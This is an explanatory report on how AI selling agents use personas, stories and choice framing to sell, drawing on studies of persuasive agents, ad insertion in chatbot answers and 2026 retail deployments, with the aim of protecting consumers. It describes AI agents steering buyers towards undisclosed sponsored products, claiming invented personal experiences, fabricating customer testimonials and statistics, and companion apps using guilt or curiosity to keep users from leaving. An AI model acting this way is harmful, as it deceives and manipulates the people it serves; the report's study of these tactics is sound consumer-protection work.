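# How AI agents use personas, stories and the framing of choices to sell, and how consumers can be protected

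## What a selling agent is and where its sales aim comes from

A selling agent is a conversational AI system with the aim, open or hidden, of getting a person to buy something. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to write fluent replies, and it talks with shoppers in ordinary sentences, often under a name and manner that a company has chosen. Older shop chat programs followed scripts, while newer ones can compare products by the criteria a shopper gives, answer objections nobody prepared for and, in some cases, take the payment. A shopping assistant becomes a selling agent once somebody builds into it a preference about what the shopper buys, though the shopper may not be able to tell the difference.

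In an invented example, a man opens the chat window of an online home-goods shop and types that he has a small flat, a dog that sheds and about $200 for a vacuum cleaner. The assistant, which the shop has named Nell, replies that dog hair is too much for a lot of cheap machines and that two models would suit him, the Corvane at $189 and the Pellow at $129. "I'd go for the Corvane," it writes. "People who start with the cheaper one often end up buying twice." Then it asks whether he would prefer delivery on Thursday or Saturday. The man cannot see that the Corvane's maker pays the shop a fee for every one sold through the chat.

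The man is the buyer and Nell is the agent. The shop is the deployer, the company that puts the agent in front of buyers and sets its instructions. The Corvane's maker is the sponsor, and the Corvane is a sponsored product, which the agent is meant to favour because someone gains from its sale. One company can fill two of these roles, as when a shop promotes its own brand. The developer that trained the language model may be another firm that doesn't know the Corvane exists.

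### One turn of the conversation

The turn begins with the man's request. In it he reveals his budget, his home, his pet and what the machine is for, which is more than he would type into a search box.

The shop's software puts the deployer's standing instructions ahead of that request and sends both to the model. Engineers call these instructions the system prompt, and the buyer normally doesn't see them. They set the agent's name, Nell, its friendly manner, the subjects it should avoid and the outcome the shop wants from the conversation. The model then writes a query for the shop's catalogue, and the search software returns, say, forty vacuum cleaners in some order.

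Next, the agent narrows forty machines to two. The man is least able to check this step, since he never learns what the other thirty-eight were. The model then writes a reply that describes the two machines, compares them, recommends one and ends with a question. By asking "Thursday or Saturday?", Nell skips over whether he wants the machine. If Nell had asked whether he has carpets, the choice would have stayed open and his answer might have changed the recommendation.

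Builders can add more steps between the request and the reply. *Persuasion Games with Large Language Models* (Ramani, V and colleagues, 2024) describes sales agents for banking, insurance and investment, built from several cooperating models. After the greetings, an analyser classifies the emotion in the buyer's last message and how the buyer is resisting, such as by asking for more information or attacking the source. A retrieval component searches for stored facts that might help. A strategist matches the resistance to a persuasion technique, using expert-written rules or, if none fits, a language model's suggestion. The sales agent uses that technique to write a reply, and a fact-checker compares it with the retrieved documents before the buyer sees it.

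The buyers in these tests were language models playing 25 different characters, and they were hard to sell to. In the runs where the characters had a random emotion, 2% of conversations ended in a purchase and 28% in any positive decision, such as visiting the site. These figures don't show how human buyers would respond. The design is more informative than the results because it shows that detecting a person's resistance and choosing an answer to it was already a routine software step in 2024. The fact-checker checks for false statements about the product, so it would let through a reply that was accurate but entirely one-sided.

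### How the sales aim gets in

The simplest way to give an agent a sales aim is to instruct it to sell. Ramani and colleagues told their banking agent to recommend credit cards that suited the user's preferences and to persuade the user to get a premium one. These tasks conflict when a user's preferences point to a free card. The insurance agent was told to sell the right policy "if it is useful to the user", a condition missing from the banking agent's task. Experiments can test how many human buyers an agent persuades when instructed this way, and whether it follows the instruction when the buyer would lose out.

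A sponsor can also pay for a place in the answer. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that the model first write an answer without advertising. Advertisers then compete to place finished advertisements between its passages, so the platform can screen each one beforehand and label it. Xu and colleagues cite earlier findings that readers have trouble recognising advertising when the model instead writes it into its own sentences, and they add that text written on the spot can include false claims about the product.

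Labelling has a drawback for the company that does it. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed the same advertisement before, early in, late in or after the answer in 258 conversations, with and without a "sponsored" label. Human annotators then compared the versions in pairs. They tended to like a version less overall when its position made the advertisement easier to notice, and the label moved their preferred position towards the end of the answer. A company that considered only user satisfaction would therefore gradually move towards advertisements that people overlook.

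The sales aim can come from the search software even when the agent's instructions are neutral. Suppose a shop's catalogue search ranks vacuum cleaners by the profit on each. A model that follows its instructions and picks the best of the first five results will still recommend profitable machines, and anyone who inspects the system prompt will find nothing wrong with it. How an agent selects products now matters commercially to large retailers. Rijo (2026), in *Walmart's AI agent Sparky turns photos of handwritten lists into carts*, describes how Walmart's assistant turned one handwritten list into a $64.21 cart, choosing the brands itself where the list named none, and asks how brands get into those picks. A shopper who writes only "ketchup" has little chance of working out whether the agent's choice was due to fit, price or margin.

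An agent can also acquire a sales aim through training. Turner-Smith, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses*, trained a model to estimate how likely a reader is to click on an advertisement inside a generated answer. They had no records of real clicks, so they used simulated readers. Their model can be used to pick the most clickable of several drafts, and they suggest also using it to train the model that writes the advertisements. An agent trained this way would have learned to write in ways that sell, and reading its instructions would not reveal that aim.

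Finally, a model may lean towards famous brands without being told to. Well-known brands take up far more space than obscure ones in the text that language models learn from, so a model is probably more likely to name them. This is an inference from how the models learn, and the strength of the bias may well differ between models. Strictly speaking, the bias is not a sales aim, because no one intends it, but that may matter little to a buyer who pays $60 more for a famous vacuum cleaner that is no better.

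### Persuasion, steering, choice framing and manipulation

Ramani and colleagues define persuasion as getting people to change their beliefs or behaviour "in accordance with a particular agenda or viewpoint". This wide definition includes plenty of honest talk. If the Corvane really does cope better with dog hair and Nell tells the man so, that is persuasion, and it is useful to him.

Steering is a still broader term for moving a buyer towards a particular option by any means, whether or not the buyer notices. Leaving thirty-eight machines out of the reply steers the man without any argument. Choice framing influences a buyer through which options are shown, their order, what they are compared with and the words used to describe them. The Corvane makes a different impression beside a cheap machine that people supposedly have to replace than it would beside a $199 machine with better test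 results.

Manipulation is influence that works by hiding its purpose or by exploiting a weakness in the buyer's judgement, and accounts differ on which of the two is essential. Nell's remark about buying twice shows why the label is hard to apply from a transcript. The remark gives the buyer a real reason if the shop has records of customers coming back to replace the Pellow, but not if the model produced it because worried buyers spend more. The transcript would be the same in both cases. If hiding the purpose is the essential feature, the hidden fee counts against Nell even if the remark is true.

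### Why advice and advertising run together in a conversation

An advertisement on a search page occupies a slot that the user can skip, with a list of competing links underneath. Xu and colleagues explain why this arrangement does not carry over to chat. Search keywords identify fairly well what a person wants, but in a conversation that changes from one paragraph to the next. An answer about a family trip to New York, for example, moves from sights to hotels to transport, and each passage suits a different advertiser. A generated answer also has no predefined slots. Xu and colleagues compare advertising in chat to native advertising, in which a publisher works a promotion into a story, except that people prepare native advertisements slowly and offline, while a chatbot has to place its advertisements within seconds.

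Another difference seems to me more important to a buyer, judging by how chatbot companies describe their product to advertisers.

The agent helps to settle what the buyer is looking for. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), ChatGPT can help people "frame the decision, establish criteria, understand alternatives" and move closer to acting. Shoppers used to get those things from different places, such as a friend, a review and a shelf. When one agent supplies all of them, sponsored criteria are harder to label than sponsored products. The Corvane has strong suction but is heavy, so if Nell tells the man that suction matters more than weight, most of the selling happens before Nell mentions any product.

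OpenAI states that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it always labels advertisements and keeps them separate. If so, ChatGPT has no stake in the particular purchase when it gives criteria for choosing a product. A retailer's own assistant does not separate answers from advertising in this way, because the seller controls the whole conversation. Even when a system discloses that a recommendation is sponsored, a substantial fraction of readers miss it, according to a 2025 finding cited by Turner-Smith and colleagues.

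### What companies had deployed by December 2026

The largest retail example with published figures is Alexa for Shopping, which Amazon created in May 2026 by merging two earlier assistants, Rufus and Alexa+. Constantin (2026), in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*, reports that, by Amazon's count, more than 400 million customers used the assistant over twelve months. That count presumably includes people who used Rufus before the merger. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also said that US customers who use the assistant spend 50% more per order than those who do not. This is a correlation, and people planning a large order may be more likely to ask for help.

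On 6 November Amazon began letting a small group of US customers shop by text message. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now*, notes that a text reply has room for only a few products, so those get nearly all the attention, and that Amazon has not said whether the text service will carry advertising. Conversations with shoppers can also start outside Amazon's shop, since in June the company put conversational prompts into display advertisements across the open web, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Drives Conversations Through AI Ads Across Open Web* (2026).

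Walmart's Sparky has been on the retailer's website and apps since 2025. It reached Canada in late October 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Walmart Canada launches AI shopping assistant Sparky* (2026). *Walmart ramps up Sparky features in time for the holidays* (Silberstein, 2026) describes new functions that recognise images and fill carts. Sparky also works inside other companies' chatbots, because an earlier way of selling through chat did poorly. From November 2025 Walmart offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout, an OpenAI feature that let people buy without leaving ChatGPT. *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026) reports that these shoppers bought at roughly a third of the rate of those who clicked through to Walmart's own site. Walmart therefore ended the trial and moved to embed Sparky in ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, with purchases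 going through its own system. A person using one chat window may thus deal with two deployers, the chatbot company and Walmart, and only Walmart owns the stock.

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the US on 9 February 2026. According to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches advertisements to the topic of the conversation and to the user's past chats and interactions with advertisements, so someone asking about recipes may see one for a meal kit. Only adults on the two cheapest plans, Free and Go, see them. By late August, the advertising business was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, and most campaigns used bidding based on clicks or results, so what advertisers spent depended on what users did. eMarketer's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks* reports that an OpenAI executive put the share of weekly users who show "commercial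 intent" at 20%. With more than a billion weekly users, that is over 200 million people.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* gives the latest figures, from 21 October: 89 countries, 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100,000 advertisers since the launch. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 countries, but adding the 26 new countries to The Information's own September figure of 63 makes 89. OpenAI next plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers in ChatGPT, which leaves unclear how visible the line between answer and advertisement will stay.

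Checkout came back in a different form. Visa built its payment network into ChatGPT in June (Fortune, 2026), and on 13 November OpenAI launched a wallet through which its personal agents, called dots, can pay for things. OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The company eventually wants agents to have more control, according to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026). The wallet is open only to US subscribers on the Pro plan, which carries no advertisements, so for now the people who see advertisements in ChatGPT cannot pay through its wallet.

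## The persona: how an agent's character affects the buyer

In the invented example, the home-goods shop gave its assistant a name (Nell), a friendly manner and opinions about vacuum cleaners. These make up Nell's persona, the character an agent presents to the buyer. A deployer can build a persona from tone (cheerful or grave, chatty or formal), claimed authority ("I'm the floor-care specialist here"), warmth, claimed experience ("my own dog sheds too") and, in some products, a face or a voice. The remark about the dog is fiction, since Nell doesn't have one.

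A persona is easy to write, but a language model may not produce it reliably. Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026) point out in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* that language models keep to an assigned personality less consistently than people keep to their own, and that it may shift during a conversation.

### How a character could affect a purchase

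Vonschallen and colleagues draw on the elaboration likelihood model, an older psychological theory that describes two ways people process a persuasive message. People weigh the arguments if they are motivated and able to think them through. Otherwise they rely on surface cues, such as whether the speaker is attractive or seems to be an expert, and the attitudes they form this way tend to be less stable. Nell's manner should matter little to the man with the dog if he compares suction, weight and price himself, but if he has no idea how to judge a vacuum cleaner, he may go by whether Nell seems knowledgeable.

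Claimed authority may work mainly by making the agent look competent, and warmth by making people like and trust it. Tone could also change the buyer's mood, which can affect a decision even if the buyer's opinion of the seller stays the same. When a warm agent remembers the buyer, the buyer may feel they have a relationship with it, which makes refusing feel rude.

A humanlike manner does not reliably increase trust. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries talk to a chatbot that they knew was an AI. Some versions had a name, a human emoji and an informal tone, some showed warmth and empathy, and some had all of these features. The version with all of them seemed more human than the plain version, but no more intelligent or competent. The researchers measured trust with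 questions and with a game played for real rewards. Trust did not rise consistently, and a design that raised it in one country could lower it in another.

Buyers may also notice different things from those the deployer intended. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked 1,100 users in ten countries what made a chatbot seem human or not, 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 22.5% mentioned how fast the chatbot replied, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth.

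### Eight characters asking for a donation

*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether an agent's character changes a decision about money. The 360 participants were from the EU and the UK and had given to charity before. Each chatted for three minutes with an agent collecting for a fictional wildlife charity. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and had one of eight personas, each combining three traits: optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional. Each participant then received 10 virtual euros and decided how much to give to the charity. In a further task, participants divided 10 euros between it and a favourite charity they had named beforehand.

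The amount people gave did not differ significantly between the eight personas (p = .07; chance alone would produce differences this large about 7% of the time). When people divided the money between two charities, the result was borderline, and no persona clearly did better than any other. Authority and reasoning style had no detectable effect on donations. Pessimistic agents tended to collect more than optimistic ones, but the difference was very small and also borderline (p = .05).

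This result is odd because the pessimistic agents did worse on most of the things that are supposed to make persuasion work. Participants trusted them less, thought them less competent, and came away in a clearly worse mood. Genç and colleagues suggest that people may have given money to relieve the bad mood, but they did not test this, and they acknowledge that psychologists dispute the theory behind it.

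Across all participants, donations were €0.97 higher for each extra point of trust in the agent and €0.92 higher for each extra point of perceived competence. If higher ratings caused people to give more, the pessimistic agents' lower ratings should have reduced donations by about 55 cents per person, but those agents collected more. Giving may partly have caused the higher ratings, since participants rated the agent after deciding on the donation, and someone who has just given money has a reason to describe the agent as trustworthy.

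A separate check with 193 people tested whether the personas came across as intended. After three minutes with one of the same agents, 88.6% correctly identified its attitude, 73.6% its reasoning style and only 59.1% its authority, with "not sure" counted as wrong. Agents meant to be optimistic and submissive did worst. Fewer than a quarter of people recognised them as submissive, perhaps because cheerfulness sounds like confidence. The instruction to sound authoritative also changed little in the agents' wording except their pronouns.

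The lack of an effect from authority is therefore weak evidence that authority doesn't matter. The agents also conveyed authority through how they spoke, so the experiment didn't test what happens when an agent claims a title or a qualification. The agents' attitude came across well, but the pessimistic ones talked about loss and death and the optimistic ones about success stories, so even the small difference in donations may be due to what the agents told people and not to their character.

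It's unclear how far these results apply to buying. In a charity appeal, as in a sale, an agent with an aim talks to a person who then decides how much to spend, but a donor gets nothing to use and has no rival product to compare. Sadness about displaced animals is also a reason to help them, whereas it gives a shopper no reason to buy a vacuum cleaner. I expect perceived competence to matter more in a shop, where the buyer depends on the agent's knowledge of the product, though this experiment can't show this. Participants also didn't risk their own money, but Genç and colleagues argue that differences between conditions should still hold with real money even if the amounts shrink. Every participant met an agent that was trying to persuade them, so the results compare characters with one another but don't measure how much the agents persuaded people overall.

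### A face and a voice

*Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested talking avatars in a task closer to shopping. In the experiment, 576 people in the US chose one product from each of four pairs: snacks, shampoo, soap and fruit. Both products in a pair had the same price, but one had less packaging. Participants made the four choices twice, and in between, all but a control group talked with an agent about sustainability for at least five minutes. Four groups each spoke aloud with a different animated avatar: a beluga whale, a likeness of the climate activist Greta Thunberg, a likeness of the actor Emma Watson, or an unnamed woman. A fifth group typed to a text chatbot.

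| Group | Average rise in low-packaging choices (out of 4) | Adjusted difference from control | Credibility of the agent (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | 1.00 | +0.49 | 5.32 |
| Greta Thunberg | 1.07 | +0.61 | 4.74 |
| Emma Watson | 0.89 | +0.48 | 5.00 |
| Unnamed woman | 0.94 | +0.40 | 4.69 |
| Text chatbot | 0.62 | 0.00 | 4.69 |
| No conversation | 0.57 | – | – |

All four avatars beat both the text chatbot and the control group, and they did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment therefore detected no extra effect on immediate choices from using a famous face or a talking whale.

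Comparing the avatar of an unnamed woman with the text chatbot best isolates the effect of the face and voice, because both agents had an ordinary identity, parallel instructions and the same facts. People who spoke with the avatar made about 0.4 more low-packaging choices than those who used the chatbot. Higher credibility does not seem to explain the difference, since both agents scored 4.69 for credibility. The picture, the synthetic voice or the act of speaking aloud could have caused it, but the experiment changed all three at once.

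More than half of the avatar groups' rise would probably have happened anyway, since people who talked to nobody also made 0.57 more low-packaging choices the second time. Answering questions about the environment and repeating the task was apparently enough to change their choices. Participants also neither paid for nor received the products they chose, and the greener option never cost more. After five minutes of talk about packaging, they could easily guess which choice the researchers hoped for. None of the groups differed significantly from the control group in pledging part of a bonus to a climate cause.

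About two months later, 287 participants came back, and only the beluga group still chose significantly more low-packaging products than the control group (0.66 more). A memorable character might therefore affect choices more over time than it does at first. The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers had run another session with the same agents in between and the beluga did not clearly outperform the other avatars.

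### A second agent that gives in

A deployer can also add a character who appears to be on the buyer's side. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), 480 people in Japan discussed healthy eating with an agent that argued for better habits. In three of the four groups, a second agent called Yuu joined as a fellow listener and began by raising doubts. Yuu came to agree in the third of five turns in two of those groups, and stayed sceptical in the other. Before the discussion, Yuu had chatted about everyday habits with participants in the group where it stayed sceptical and in one of the two where it came to agree.

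Participants' own acceptance jumped in the turn in which Yuu agreed. Among those who had chatted with Yuu beforehand, attitudes shifted 0.63 points more on a five-point scale when Yuu agreed than when it did not. When Yuu agreed, attitudes shifted 0.43 points less among participants who had not had the friendly chat first.

The comparison with the remaining group does not fully support the paper's title. People who faced the persuader alone changed their attitudes about as much as people who watched Yuu give in, with no significant difference. The clearest effect was that a companion who stayed unconvinced made the persuader less effective than having no companion did. A shop that added an agreeable "fellow customer" to its chat might therefore gain little, but a sceptical one could protect the buyer.

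The measure also has a weakness, because participants reported before the conversation how they ate, and afterwards how they would like to eat. Most people would like to eat better than they do, so part of the measured difference was probably there before the conversation. This shouldn't favour one group over another, but it means the scores are poor evidence of lasting change.

### Companion apps when the user says goodbye

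The sense of relationship should be strongest in companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character and earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how these characters reply when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six apps. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye contained an emotional appeal, such as guilt, neediness or a hint that the user would miss something. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no such appeals, so a companion app can evidently work without them.

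De Freitas and colleagues then tested the appeals on 1,161 people, who chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and said goodbye. When Jessie replied with a neutral farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed 16 seconds. When Jessie replied "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.6 more messages and stayed 98 seconds. Curiosity explained much of that effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the more forceful appeals. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the extra messages. Of the people who kept typing after an appeal, three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely, some of them reassuring the software.

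That politeness is the best sign here that a persona can lead people to treat software with the manners they would show a person. But the "one more thing" reply did not need a relationship to work. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, it was as effective after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. Jessie's character also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment measured the effect of a single line, not of the persona.

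Some appeals are riskier for the company than others. Needy or coercive replies made people more inclined to quit the app and to warn others about it. The "one more thing" reply held people longest, yet did no worse than a neutral goodbye on either measure. People do have some defence, because curiosity keeps them in the conversation less when they perceive an intent to manipulate, according to HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt*, a 2026 summary of the research.

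All of this evidence is about whether people stay in a chat, and nobody in these experiments bought anything. A selling agent could try the same line on a buyer who wants to think it over, and a longer chat would give it more chances to sell. Whether this would lead to more purchases is unknown.

### How much to credit to the persona

This evidence suggests that an agent's character accounts for only a small part of what people decide. None of these experiments found that people parted with more of their own money when only the character changed and the arguments and medium stayed the same. The avatars' advantage comes closest to a persona effect on product choice, but it came from the face, voice and speech together, and the choices cost participants nothing.

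Records of real sales suggest that a seller's conduct matters, though the sellers were human. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, scored 60 conversations in which staff of a Chinese matchmaking platform sold its service to parents of unmarried adults. Conversations that ended in payment scored higher on how well staff found out what the parent needed and judged when to press ahead. These are correlations, and parents who already meant to buy may have answered more questions. The platform's AI consultant reached the closing stage in 72% of the conversations examined, but no parent in them reached the trust threshold that Chen and colleagues had set. This is consistent with trust mattering for an expensive, personal purchase, but it does not show that a warmer persona would have earned that trust.

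The experiments with people also mostly used a single conversation of three to fifteen minutes. A persona may matter more in an assistant that someone uses every week for years, because the person has far more time to become familiar with it. A retailer could test this by giving the same recommendations with and without the persona and comparing the number of orders.

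## Storytelling: why a story can sell better than a list of features

The charity's agents differed in what they told people as well as in manner. Similarly, a selling agent can give a buyer facts about a product or tell her about somebody who used it.

### One pair of shoes, described twice

Suppose a woman who works in a café kitchen writes to a shop's agent that her feet ache by the end of every shift. The shop wants to sell her the Halden, an invented work shoe. The agent could reply with a list:

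- Foam midsole, 28 mm at the heel
- Slip-resistant rubber sole
- 310 g per shoe
- Removable insole, wide fitting available
- $145, with returns for 60 days

Or it could reply with a story:

> Marta runs a bakery and stands on a tiled floor from four in the morning. Last winter she started sitting on the flour sacks between batches, and told her daughter she might sell the bakery. Then her sister left a pair of Haldens by the back door. Marta put them on mostly to be polite. That Saturday she closed at two, walked home the long way by the river, and noticed at her front door that she hadn't thought about her feet all day.

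Marta resembles the buyer because both spend their working day standing on a hard kitchen floor. Her problem starts as sore feet, but within two sentences she may lose her bakery. The story turns when her sister leaves the shoes by the door, and the walk home presents them as the solution. The agent never writes that Haldens relieve pain. The buyer draws that conclusion herself, so she has no stated claim to dispute.

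The story leaves out the price and the alternatives, which might include a cheaper shoe, a $25 rubber mat or a visit to a doctor. The buyer also can't tell how typical Marta is, because the story could be true even if nine in ten customers noticed no difference.

The list also has gaps. Most people can tell little from "28 mm of foam" about how a shoe feels after nine hours on tiles, and a truthful account from a real baker would help them judge.

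### What absorption does to a reader

Psychologists call absorption in a story "narrative transportation". *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000), the standard account, describes a state in which attention, mental imagery and feeling all focus on the events of the story. An absorbed reader may not notice someone entering the room, and may not recall facts that contradict the story.

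Becoming absorbed in a story could change a reader's beliefs in three ways. Absorbed readers argue less with what the story implies. Vivid imagery makes the events feel more like direct experience, which shapes attitudes strongly. Readers also grow attached to the characters, whose experiences and beliefs then carry more weight. An absorbed reader therefore takes neither of the two routes in the elaboration likelihood model, because she concentrates hard, but on what will happen next rather than on the arguments.

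Green and Brock measured absorption by asking readers to rate 15 statements, including one about whether they could picture themselves in the scene. In the first of four experiments, 97 students read a nine-page true story about a little girl whom a psychiatric patient stabs to death in a shopping mall. The more absorbed half thought more warmly of the girl than the less absorbed half did. They also thought such violence was more common, although the story made no claim about how common stabbings are.

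The second experiment, with 69 students, tested whether absorbed readers produce fewer counter-arguments. After reading the same story, participants circled every "false note", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or made no sense. The more absorbed readers circled about 4 passages on average, compared with about 10.5 for the less absorbed. This fits the theory, but the influence could also run the other way, because a reader who keeps noticing implausible details will struggle to become absorbed.

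To show that absorption in a story changes beliefs, the researchers had to vary how absorbed readers were. They told some students to look for words too hard for a fourth-grader, but several said they got caught up in the murder in the story and forgot the task. The method did not work until the fourth experiment, which used a milder story about a starving boy and his dog on an ice floe. On a 1-to-7 scale of beliefs about loyalty and friendship, ordinary readers averaged 4.86, readers looking for hard words 4.65, and people who had not read the story 4.50.

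The story changed readers' beliefs, and absorption seems to account for a small part of the change. The gap of 0.21 between the two groups of readers was no longer statistically significant (p = .10) once the researchers adjusted for how well each reader remembered the plot. All the readers were students, and none had to make a decision or pay for anything.

### Stories about products

Marketing researchers took up the idea quickly. *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues, 2014) pooled 132 results from 76 articles, using "consumer" for anyone who receives a story. The table gives the average correlation between people's absorption in a story and their responses to it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

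| Response to the story | Correlation with absorption |
|---|---|
| Feelings in line with the story | .57 |
| Attitudes in line with the story | .44 |
| Intentions in line with the story | .31 |
| Beliefs in line with the story | .26 |
| Critical thoughts | –.20 |

Absorption in a story is linked most strongly to feelings, and the link weakens as the measures get closer to action. Its correlation with intentions is .31, which means that differences in absorption go with about a tenth of the variation in what people intend to do. The researchers left out behaviour because they had too few data on what people actually did. Reduced counter-arguing, which is central to the theory, has one of the weakest links to absorption in the table.

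These figures also don't show whether a story sells better than a list, because they come from comparing more absorbed people with less absorbed people, nearly always by questionnaire. Someone who already likes running shoes may get more absorbed in a story about running. The closest evidence in the review is an advertising experiment by Chang, in which a narrative advertisement produced more absorption and warmer feelings than one built on arguments.

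Readers were more absorbed in a story when they could identify with a character (.20), imagine the plot (.29) and believe that such events might happen (.27). Marta's story meets all three conditions. It also helps if the reader knows the subject. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds* (Green, 2004), 152 students read a story about a gay man at his college fraternity's reunion, and those with relevant knowledge or experience became more absorbed.

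In a second meta-analysis, *Storytelling in the digital era*, covering 138 results from 64 articles, van Laer, Feiereisen and Visconti (2019) found that the link between absorption and persuasion was stronger for commercial stories (.45) than for others (.29). They attribute this to people being used to pushy, argument-based advertising and not expecting a sales pitch inside a story, and they warn that the advantage may wear off as people learn to expect one. They also cite evidence that a narrative advertisement persuades less when its manipulative intent is obvious.

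In their comparisons, the link was also stronger when ordinary users had produced the story than when professionals had (.40 against .29), and when people received it alone rather than in company (.37 against .27). Most people chat with a shopping assistant alone. But all of these comparisons are between different sets of studies, which may have differed in other ways too.

### What an agent can do that a printed advertisement cannot

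A shoe company that prints Marta's story has to hope that a baker reads it. An AI agent can wait until a buyer mentions her job and her feet, then tell a story about someone like her. For a security guard with a bad knee, it can make the main character a security guard. Green's result with the fraternity story suggests that this might work because buyers know their own kind of day best.

The agent can also continue the story in response to what the buyer says. Suppose she replies that she has already tried gel insoles and they were useless. The agent's next message can add that Marta has a drawer full of gel insoles, which turns the buyer's reason for doubt into another way Marta resembles her. The agent can also pause before the ending to ask the buyer a question. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of experiments in this field, lists this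 kind of back-and-forth as one of the things that make language models persuasive, along with fitting the message to the person and staying consistent over a long exchange.

The evidence is mixed on whether fitting a message to its reader makes it more persuasive. In live debates described by Noels and colleagues, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as human opponents, and more persuasive than they were when it had a little personal information. Another experiment in their survey found no clear advantage for political messages aimed at particular kinds of people over good general ones. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) divided 835 Americans among five kinds of text on ten political issues. The texts that GPT-4 had fitted to each reader's profile changed attitudes no more than neutral texts did. None of these messages were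 stories about products, but the results are a reason not to assume that a customer who bakes will buy because the character in a story bakes too.

Conversation may even make a story less absorbing, because distraction reduces absorption. In a chat, the reader has to stop every few sentences to reply, which gives her regular chances to step back and ask what the shoes cost. The stories in the early experiments were also three to nine pages long, while Marta's is a single paragraph, and it is uncertain how absorbed anyone can become in a story that short.

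### Invented customers

The shop may never have had a customer like Marta. A language model can invent one in seconds, giving her the buyer's own job and complaint and a happy ending. It can also invent a past for itself ("I was on my feet in kitchens for years before I found these"), as Nell did when it claimed to own a dog that sheds. This invented testimony relies on whatever trust people place in someone who has been in their position.

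A real customer's story is weak evidence about a shoe, because a baker whose feet still hurt would have told a different one. The model can invent Marta's happy ending however bad the shoe is, so the buyer learns nothing about the shoe from it. An agent can also embellish a real review, for example by adding a river walk that the reviewer never mentioned. The buyer can't tell these cases apart in the chat window.

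If the agent adds that Marta is only an illustration, this may do little to reduce the story's influence. In early experiments, Green and Brock told some readers that the story was fiction and others that it was fact, which made almost no difference to how absorbed they became or what they believed. Many readers in the first three experiments misremembered which they had been told, so in the fourth everyone had to answer a question about it before starting. Of the 84 people in the fiction group, 83 then remembered correctly, and the story influenced them as much as it influenced the others. However, nobody was selling anything in these experiments, and Green and Brock expect people to be less willing to suspend disbelief for an advertiser they know is making false claims.

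Making things up can help an agent persuade people in a debate. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents told to invent plausible statistics changed people's positions more often than standard human arguments did. The agents also tailored their arguments to each person, however, so the invented statistics may not explain the whole effect. Stories about made-up people could also have a different effect than made-up statistics.

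### Machine-written explanations and human stories online

In research on machine-written "narratives", the word sometimes means any explanation written in ordinary sentences. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people make 20 judgements each, either on whether a student would pass a course or on whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also read the model's explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

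The explanations did not make people's judgements more accurate. People who saw them followed the model more often, though the increase was statistically clear only for the neutral style and tapered off in the most persuasive one. In an unplanned analysis, people who saw explanations also followed the model more often when it was wrong.

These explanations have no character like Marta and no plot, so they don't test storytelling. But if connected sentences alone make people more willing to go along with a machine, a story may outsell a bulleted list partly because it is written in sentences. A test of storytelling has to allow for that effect.

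The other large study examined real stories, but people wrote them. *ARGUS* (Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues, 2026) analysed 963,253 comments from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. The poster marks any comment that succeeds. The comments date from 2013 to 2015, well before ChatGPT. Seven students rated 620 posts and comments for how story-like they were, and the researchers used these ratings to train software that scored the rest.

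A comment that was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between comments) more story-like had 57% higher odds of changing the poster's mind, after allowing for its length and author. Only about 1 comment in 90 succeeded, so this is a rise from roughly 1.1% to 1.8%.

Of the separate ingredients, curiosity about missing details was linked to the largest increase in odds, at 82%. Suspense was linked to a 16% increase, clear characters to 3%, and an orderly sequence of events to 6%. Greater surprise was linked to 11% lower odds. Curiosity also kept people talking to a companion app that had "one more thing" to say, so a selling agent might gain more by withholding the end of Marta's story than by describing her bakery in detail.

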